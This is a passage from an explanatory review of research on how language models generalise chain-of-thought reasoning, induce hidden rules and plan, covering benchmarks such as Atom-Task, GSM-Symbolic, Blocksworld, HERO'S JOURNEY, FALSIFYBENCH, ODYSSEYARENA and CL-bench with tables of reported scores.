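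Accuracy still fell faster than it would if every step were equally likely to fail. A model that solves 91.8% of three-step problems should then solve 0.918³, or 77%, of nine-step problems, but the model trained on single steps solved only 22%. The likely reason is that each of its training examples listed one operation, while a nine-step problem begins with a list of nine, so familiar operations appeared in unfamiliar text. Training on three-step chains, with the same total number of steps, removed most of this loss.

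The closest equivalent to DataAlchemy's test of new combinations used training data in which one operation appeared only by itself and never in a longer chain. The models then had to use it together with the others:

| Operation that training showed only alone | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.5% | 97.1% | 92.7% | 87.1% |
| Move the first letter | 96.5% | 91.9% | 86.9% | 80.1% |
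| Remove duplicates | 97.9% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 76.7% |
| Swap pairs | 96.8% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 70.7% |
| Double | 93.6% | 84.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% |

To check whether the models needed to write the full state, Liang and colleagues repeated this experiment with chains that left out the current input and the remaining operations. Average accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems, but it fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step ones. The query still contained the complete list of operations, so the model could in principle work out which step it was on, but this evidently became harder as the chain got longer.

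*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for planning routes on maps with obstacles. Every model did worse on maps unlike those in training, especially when the start and the goal were further apart. But models that wrote both coordinates and a description of the map did much better on two difficult distribution shifts than models that wrote only one of these or no reasoning.

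The last experiment used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 30,000 problems from a related collection, MetaMathQA:

| Model | Before training | Trained with steps | Trained without steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2.5% | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.4% | 79.2% | 19.4% |

Liang and colleagues also selected training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of the answer. Accuracy stayed between 36.6% and 38.7% for Llama and between 78.6% and 79.5% for Qwen. This is only mild evidence of generalisation, because the training collection is so closely related to GSM8K that even the selected problems may have been quite similar to the test problems. Atom-Task is the better experiment because the researchers controlled which chains the fine-tuning data contained.

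### Familiar steps in unfamiliar states

Zhao and colleagues' Qwen model failed at two steps, while Liang and colleagues' smaller Qwen model usually managed nine. Pretraining can't explain this, since both models had it. The fine-tuning was very different, though:

| | Qwen3-14B in DataAlchemy | Qwen3-4B in Atom-Task (three-step chains) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2 | 5 |
| Possible combinations in training | 1 to 3 | 125 |
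| Examples processed in fine-tuning | About 3 million | About 5,000 |
| New combinations solved | 0.01% (two steps) | 79.3% (nine steps) |

With 125 possible chains, no operation reliably predicts the next one, so the easiest way to do well is to read the current string and the next operation on the list. This works equally well for chains of any length. With only three combinations, the first operation in the query can be enough to determine the second. Training then includes shifts, but never in the state that follows an earlier shift. Three million examples also give a model many chances to fit such regularities exactly.

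Both results therefore fit the principle that a chain of thought carries over to a new problem if each step, in the state where the model needs it, resembles the training data. The state must include everything that influences the model's next token. In the DataAlchemy example with APPL, the line the model had just written (PPLA, with a shift remaining) looked like many lines in its training data, but the model could still see the original query, which was new. The two experiments differ in several ways, so it isn't certain which difference matters most. Atom-Task also put one worked example in each prompt, but this can't account for the gap, because the model trained on three-step chains still solved 82.5% of seven-step problems without the example.

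*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between a benefit and a drawback of reasoning in steps. The benefit is that a chain of thought can turn an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. A model that has learned only single-digit multiplication, multiplication by ten and addition can work out 7 × 26 from 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. The drawback is that an early mistake changes the later questions. If the model wrote 7 × 2 = 15, it would go on to add 150 and 42, and its answer would be wrong even if it got every later step right. The paper proves that the damage can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, depending on how strongly each step reacts to errors in the previous ones.

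### Changed versions of familiar maths problems

Outside researchers can't check which steps were in a deployed model's training data. So they often take problems the model has probably seen, change details that shouldn't matter, and measure how far accuracy falls.

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, with losses between 0.3% and 9.2% according to The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*. Other versions added clauses that made the problem harder, or a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models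 were matching patterns in their training data instead of reasoning.

The evidence from changed names and numbers now looks weak. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, a difference Mirzadeh and colleagues had not considered significant. When they accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

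The remaining failures had several apparent causes. Phi-2's performance loss disappeared when it wrote Python code and a computer did the calculations, so the cause was probably arithmetic errors. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the format made it list the known quantities first. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

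A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With only 100 original problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of about four points. Comparing each problem with its own variants reduces this uncertainty, but a small loss could still go undetected. Most models lost accuracy, but that isn't conclusive either, because all were tested on the same 100 problems, which may have been slightly easier than their variants. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was new.

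The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the newest test, repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It reproduced the original result at first, but found a far smaller effect after removing problems in which the extra clause might reasonably affect the answer. For instance, if a problem asks for the price of 12 pens and mentions that three are broken, a careful reader might leave those three out. A model that does so has made a questionable assumption about the problem's meaning, but it hasn't necessarily failed to reason.

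*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) tested seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems, each at several strengths. Distracting context in the prompt made performance collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model. However, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, still use natural variations of simple problems to expose weaknesses in both reasoning models and ordinary ones.

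### Planning with blocks

Planning problems are harder to solve by recalling an answer, because a program can generate new ones of any size. It can also check every plan. In Blocksworld, a classic example, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus using demonstrations with written reasoning, which ranged from very general advice to a procedure for one narrow kind of stacking problem. The reasoning helped substantially only when it was very specific to the problem. Even then, accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the demonstrations.

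This shift was relative to the demonstrations, not the training data, so the study mainly tested whether a prompt can teach a model a general procedure. A correct procedure for three blocks also works for 20, but the models had evidently not learned one they could carry out reliably.

More recent models do far better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The two demonstrations in each prompt came from other domains, so the models couldn't copy a procedure from them. In a second version of every task, random strings replaced all the names of objects and actions. The table also includes Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that won one track of a 2023 planning competition.

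| Solver | All tasks (360) | With random names | Blocksworld (45) | With random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

When the names became meaningless, DeepSeek-R1 solved about 40% fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. The older reasoning model therefore relied heavily on familiar words, and the newer one hardly did. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the domain from its structure alone, as with Blocksworld, so it may have recalled methods from its training data. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because random names reduced its total by seven tasks both in the four domains it consistently recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never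 recognised (from 141 to 134).

In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This usually takes more moves than necessary, but it works for any number of blocks, and each move looks much like the one before. On Liang and colleagues' account, a procedure like this should carry over to longer problems as long as the model keeps track of where the blocks are. Several models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps in another domain.

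Gemini was still well behind the specialised planners in some domains. It solved 16 of the 45 tasks in Rovers, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu, and 15 in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, compared with 22. It also needed far more computation, and on some of the tasks with random names it used all 65,536 reasoning tokens it was allowed.

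## Games and benchmarks in which the rule must be discovered

The planning tasks came with a full description of what each move does, but in other tests the model has to discover the rules. The best-known are the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, most of which Claude Opus 5 could solve by July 2026. These puzzles supply the demonstrations, and the model only has to give an answer. Newer tests also require a model to choose its own evidence, act on the rule over many steps or find what it needs in a long document. Most published scores on these newer tests are for models from 2025 and early 2026, which are weaker than the best models of December 2026.

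### Past episodes of a text game

HERO'S JOURNEY, which Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) released in June 2026, is a text game in which the player has to buy the right weapon, travel to a guardian and defeat it. The prompt describes earlier heroes who defeated other guardians. The right weapon depends on the guardian's class and role, and in the simplest task each of these adds a fixed amount to the weapon's size:

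| Guardian | Weapon size |
|---|---|
| Merchant, berserker | 2 |
| Merchant, prophet | 3 |
| Ranger, prophet | 4 |
| Ranger, berserker (query) | ? |

Replacing a merchant with a ranger adds one, so the answer is 3. In three other tasks, class and role determine the weapon in different ways. In four more, the same kinds of rule determine the steps of the quest, such as whether to perform a ritual or drink a potion, and whether to do it before or after buying the weapon. The demonstrations always contain enough information to determine the rule, and four irrelevant episodes.

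A player can try again after choosing the wrong weapon. If there are n options and the player succeeds on attempt t, the efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1).

This is 1 for succeeding at once and 0 for succeeding on the last attempt. The game score is the success rate times the average efficiency. A player that ignored the demonstrations and tried the options in random order would still average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / (n − 1). Zheng and colleagues don't give this baseline, but it changes how some of the scores look:

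| Hidden rule | Random order | Humans | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon: class and role add up to its size | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Weapon: class sets size, role sets colour | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Weapon: class decides whether role sets size or colour | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Weapon: class sets size, but one role overrides it | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
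| Steps: class and role add up to the number of rituals | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Steps: class sets the action, role sets its place | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Steps: class decides whether role sets action or place | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Steps: class sets both, but one role overrides it | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

In the game, humans averaged 0.64 and GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the six models, averaged 0.51. The gap was wider when they were asked to state the rule, with humans scoring 0.71 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.41. The human lead in the game comes entirely from the tasks about steps. On the tasks about weapons, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.71 and humans 0.68. The human figures are rough, because only seven people took part and they were given a single version of each task. Participants also lost points by mistyping names and going to the wrong place.

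The task with size and colour provides the best evidence that models can induce a rule. The right combination never appears in the demonstrations, so a model can't succeed immediately by copying, yet both models in the table scored above 0.9. GPT-5.4-mini did equally well when the classes, roles and weapons had meaningless names. In four of the eight tasks, scores tended to rise until the demonstrations were enough to determine the rule, then levelled off even when Zheng and colleagues provided twice as many.

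By contrast, when the class decided whether the role set the weapon's size or colour, all six models scored between 0.23 and 0.38, close to the score expected from random order. As the number of demonstrations changed, scores on this task followed the chance of succeeding by copying a weapon from the prompt.

Failures with steps have more than one cause. When GPT-5.4-mini only had to name the right procedure, its accuracy was 27 points higher than its game score, so it often identified the procedure but failed to carry it out efficiently. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.42 for stating the rule about an action and its place, but only 0.03 for following it. Again, no demonstration shows the right procedure, and a model that keeps repeating procedures from the prompt would do worse than one that tries everything. The 512-token limit on replies also left reasoning models little room to work out a rule.

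Some models may fail to find a rule because they don't check their first idea. Zheng and colleagues tried a method in which the model proposes a rule and revises it if a demonstration contradicts it. With this method, Qwen3.5-27B's score on size and colour rose from 0.42 to 0.87, but the method did not reliably help with steps.

### Choosing which cases to test

Unlike HERO'S JOURNEY, where the prompt supplies the evidence, *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, June 2026) has models choose the evidence themselves. The game is based on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any increasing sequence, but people tended to assume "even numbers increasing by two" and to test triples that fit that guess, such as 8, 10, 12. These tests could never reveal their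 mistake, because the triples also fit the actual rule.

FALSIFYBENCH uses words instead of numbers. In one game, the first three items are "pocketed bat", "skimmer" (a seabird) and "tarsius glis" (a small primate), and the rule is that all three must be animals. Suppose that the player's hypothesis is "vertebrates". A confirming test proposes items that fit the hypothesis, and a falsifying test proposes items that don't:

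| Items proposed | Kind of test | Reply | What the player learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, trout, sparrow | Confirming | Fits the rule | The hypothesis could still be right, or too narrow |
| Ant, crab, snail | Falsifying | Fits the rule | The hypothesis is too narrow |
| Oak, rose, fern | Falsifying | Doesn't fit | The rule isn't as broad as "living things" |

Falsifying tests aren't always better than confirming ones. If the rule were "mammals", the confirming test with a dog, a trout and a sparrow would fail, showing that "vertebrates" is too broad. But Bertolazzi and colleagues drew the first items from a narrow part of each category so that most hypotheses would start out too narrow.

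Twelve models were tested on 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%, while the best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%. Small reasoning models did worse than all the models without reasoning (21% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for GPT-5-Nano). Confirming tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the share of confirming tests and success was −0.78.

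This suggests that poor choice of evidence is a major cause of failure, but it can't be the only one, because a wrong guess didn't end the game. A player could also work upwards by guessing "mammals", then "vertebrates", then "animals". Some models instead turned to irrelevant features. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, at least one of its hypotheses was about the words themselves, such as their first letter. However, lost games lasted all 20 turns, which gave a model more chances to propose such a hypothesis.

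### The same tasks with and without the rules

A direct way to separate finding a rule from applying it is to tell the player the rule. In *ODYSSEYARENA* (February 2026), Xu, Yan and colleagues did this with four simulated environments. In one, the player has to turn on all the lights, but each light responds only under a hidden condition. For example, light 3 might work only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. The player has 200 steps to work out the conditions and finish.

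| Task (hidden information) | Humans | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, rules hidden | Rules given | GPT-5, rules hidden | Rules given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights (when each one responds) | 81.7% | 44.2% | 100% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Software installation (which versions work together) | 77.5% | 65.8% | 96.7% | 62.5% | 96.7% |
| Share trading (what moves each price) | +92.6% | +67.7% | +135.5% | +17.3% | +132.0% |
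| Power grid (cycles in wind and solar output) | 25.0% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

The trading figures are profits, and the others are success rates. In the lights task, both models could apply the rules perfectly when given them, so their failures must come from not discovering the rules. Even DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning, rose from 18.3% to 96.7%. In the software task, weaker models gained much less from being given the rules, and Grok 4 Fast gained nothing.

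In the power grid, by contrast, knowing the rules didn't help. The player has to meet demand for 120 days within limits on cost, carbon and stability, which is evidently difficult even with full information. The scores with rules are consistent with a single run of 30 tasks, so Gemini's fall from 30% to 17% could be chance.

Xu and colleagues examined 47 of Gemini's failed runs and often found several causes in the same run. In 38 of them, the model explored too little and settled on a poor strategy. For instance, if it turned on light 2 and then light 3 worked, it might conclude that light 3 depended only on light 2, without testing light 1. In 27, it failed to use information it had already gathered. Poor planning was a factor in only two.

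The second cause may partly reflect how the researchers ran the models. The prompt kept earlier actions and results but dropped the model's earlier reasoning, so a model that had worked out part of a rule had to do so again at the next step. The length of the record also seems to have hurt performance. In the software task, Gemini's success rate rose from 65.8% to 76.7% when the prompt kept 100 turns of history instead of 200, but fell to 70.8% with 50.

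In the trading task, the hidden rule is roughly linear, with each price change equal to a weighted sum of market factors plus noise. A short program that estimated the weights by least squares made a 197% profit, far more than Gemini or the human players. The data therefore contained enough evidence to trade much more profitably, but Gemini used only part of it.

### Rules that change without warning

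*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026. A model must choose one of four actions, from weakest to strongest, in settings such as healthcare or cybersecurity. Each case lists measurements, and a hidden rule determines the best action from a few of them. The model can invent cases to see how well each action would do, and it decides how many to try. Partway through and without notice, the benchmark replaces one relevant measurement with another and reverses the effect of a third.

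In the next table, 0% accuracy is what random choices would achieve and 100% is perfect. The last column measures how well the model identified what had changed.

| Model | Accuracy | Average number of cases tried | Changes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0% |

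Accuracy across the eight models rose by an average of 9.4 points when the prompt also kept the earlier cases on which the model had been scored, and by 6.2 points when the rule stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points when Wang and colleagues forced the models to try more cases. They infer that the models learn fairly well from good evidence but choose uninformative cases. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how informative the cases were, and the scored cases, which the models hadn't chosen, also gave them more evidence.

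In 36% of the relevant games, the models also described the rule the same way before and after it changed. They were better at detecting that a different measurement mattered than that a familiar one now had the opposite effect. This resembles the difficulty of overriding the usual meaning of a label.

### Rules in long documents

CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) mostly tests whether models can apply new knowledge from the prompt. Experts wrote or adapted 500 documents, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and wrote 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the documents, one model solved under 1% of the tasks, so memorised knowledge was of little use.

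In one task, a user wants to send hazardous material by drone in gusty wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with the command "force_launch_override", which is not in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. The response met two of the four criteria, which counts as a failure.

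| Model (all with reasoning) | All tasks | Discovery and simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 11.7% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| Average of ten models | 17.2% | 11.7% |

These scores are low partly because a model must meet every criterion to solve a task, and each task has 16.6 criteria on average. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria, independently of the others, would solve only 24% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 may therefore have got most details right in many of the tasks it failed.

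Dou and colleagues attribute the low scores on discovery and simulation to the difficulty of inducing laws from data, but their more detailed results don't fit this explanation well. On tasks with experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both higher than their overall scores. The category's average is low because of tasks with observational data and simulated environments, where a model may have to track a complicated situation without discovering any law. The category also has the longest documents, with an average input of about 16,700 tokens compared with 10,400 for the whole benchmark.

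Every model whose results Dou and colleagues broke down by length did worse on longer inputs, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost over 20 points between the shortest and the longest. Among GPT-5.1's failures, 55% involved ignoring something in the document, 62% misusing something in it, and 35% using the wrong format, with many failures showing more than one of these errors. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

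### Matching frequencies without following the rule

Simpler tests leave fewer possible causes for a failure. *InductionBench* (Hua and colleagues, 2025), as Wang and colleagues describe it, tests whether models can infer the transformation behind a fixed set of observations. The models don't have to explore or carry out a long series of actions, yet according to the paper's subtitle, they "fail in the simplest complexity class".

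Rock-Paper-Scissors can be used to test whether a model has learned a player's rule or only the move frequencies it produces. Suppose one player chooses at random, picking rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while the other always copies the first player's last move. Over a long game, the two players' move frequencies will be almost the same. A model that chose at random in the same proportions would match the copier's frequencies, but it would predict the copier's next move correctly only 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5% of the time.

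*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) used games like this. Models saw 100 to 1,000 rounds, identified each player's strategy from a list, and in some tests continued the game. A simple statistical program identified every strategy correctly, but the seven model set-ups made mistakes and generally did worse with longer histories. Of 282 strategies that models got wrong, 42% still led to almost exactly the right frequencies (a total variation distance of at most 0.02), so realistic-looking play is poor evidence that a model has found the rule.

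Models also made mistakes after finding it. Wang and colleagues gave them the true history before each move and asked only for the next one, so earlier mistakes couldn't accumulate:

| Model | Next move right, strategy identified | Next move right, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning version | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chat version | 66.7% | 52.5% |

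When the rule depended only on the opponent's last move, GPT-5-mini made the wrong move 30% of the time even when it had named the right strategy. Reasoning largely removed this problem in DeepSeek. When the rule depended on the last two rounds, the reasoning version still identified most strategies but followed them less consistently over a long game.

A harder version used random sequences made up of three different letters, in which the probability of the next letter depended on up to eight previous ones. Most models did much worse when it depended on eight. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible histories and the prompts contained at most 2,048 letters, so most histories couldn't have appeared. But giving the models the probabilities didn't consistently help, which suggests that the lack of evidence wasn't the only problem.

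### How people learn the same rules

Human players did better than the models in most of these games, but that doesn't mean that models learn differently from people. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, July 2025) compared language models with people on learning the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy". People in the original experiment saw small sets of shapes and were told after each set which ones were wudsy. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set".

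Across four experiments, language models predicted people's answers at least as well as the best earlier models, which are Bayesian and have built-in logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not". The language models did this without having such operations built in. They also seemed to infer different rules from the Bayesian models, so they probably don't just reproduce the same method.

The finding is about resemblance, including in errors, so it doesn't show that a model reliably finds the right rule. Loo and colleagues also adjusted some models' weights for the task, which goes beyond in-context learning.

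### Success without stating the rule

A model can induce a rule without being able to state it. In HERO'S JOURNEY, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.58 on the task with size and colour, where random order would give 0.23 and copying a weapon from the demonstrations never works. The model therefore seems to have learned at least part of the rule, yet it scored only 0.20 for stating it. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0 for stating the rule in which class decides what role controls, but its game score on that task was 0.35, which is little evidence of learning because the baseline was 0.29.

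The ability to state the rules correlated more strongly with success in people (rank correlation 0.85) than in the models (0.54). Asking for the rule is therefore a useful second test, but a model can also state a rule correctly and fail to use it, as GPT-OSS-120B did with the steps of the quest and GPT-5-mini did with Rock-Paper-Scissors.

A stated rule can also fit every example without being the general one. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested this with incomplete descriptions of small invented worlds. To use real animals as an analogy, "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" would explain why several observed rats and squirrels are mammals, but "all rodents are mammals" is simpler and also covers hamsters. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, found the simplest explanation over 80% of the time when the world was simple and only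 one fact was missing. In more complex worlds, they often gave explanations that covered every observation but weren't the simplest.

Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, found a similar problem when models wrote logical formulas to classify objects. Many formulas that classified every training object correctly were long lists of special cases. When a program reported each formula's exact errors and helped repair them, the share of problems solved was 6 to 25 percentage points higher than with repeated unaided attempts. Finding short formulas that also worked on new objects remained harder.
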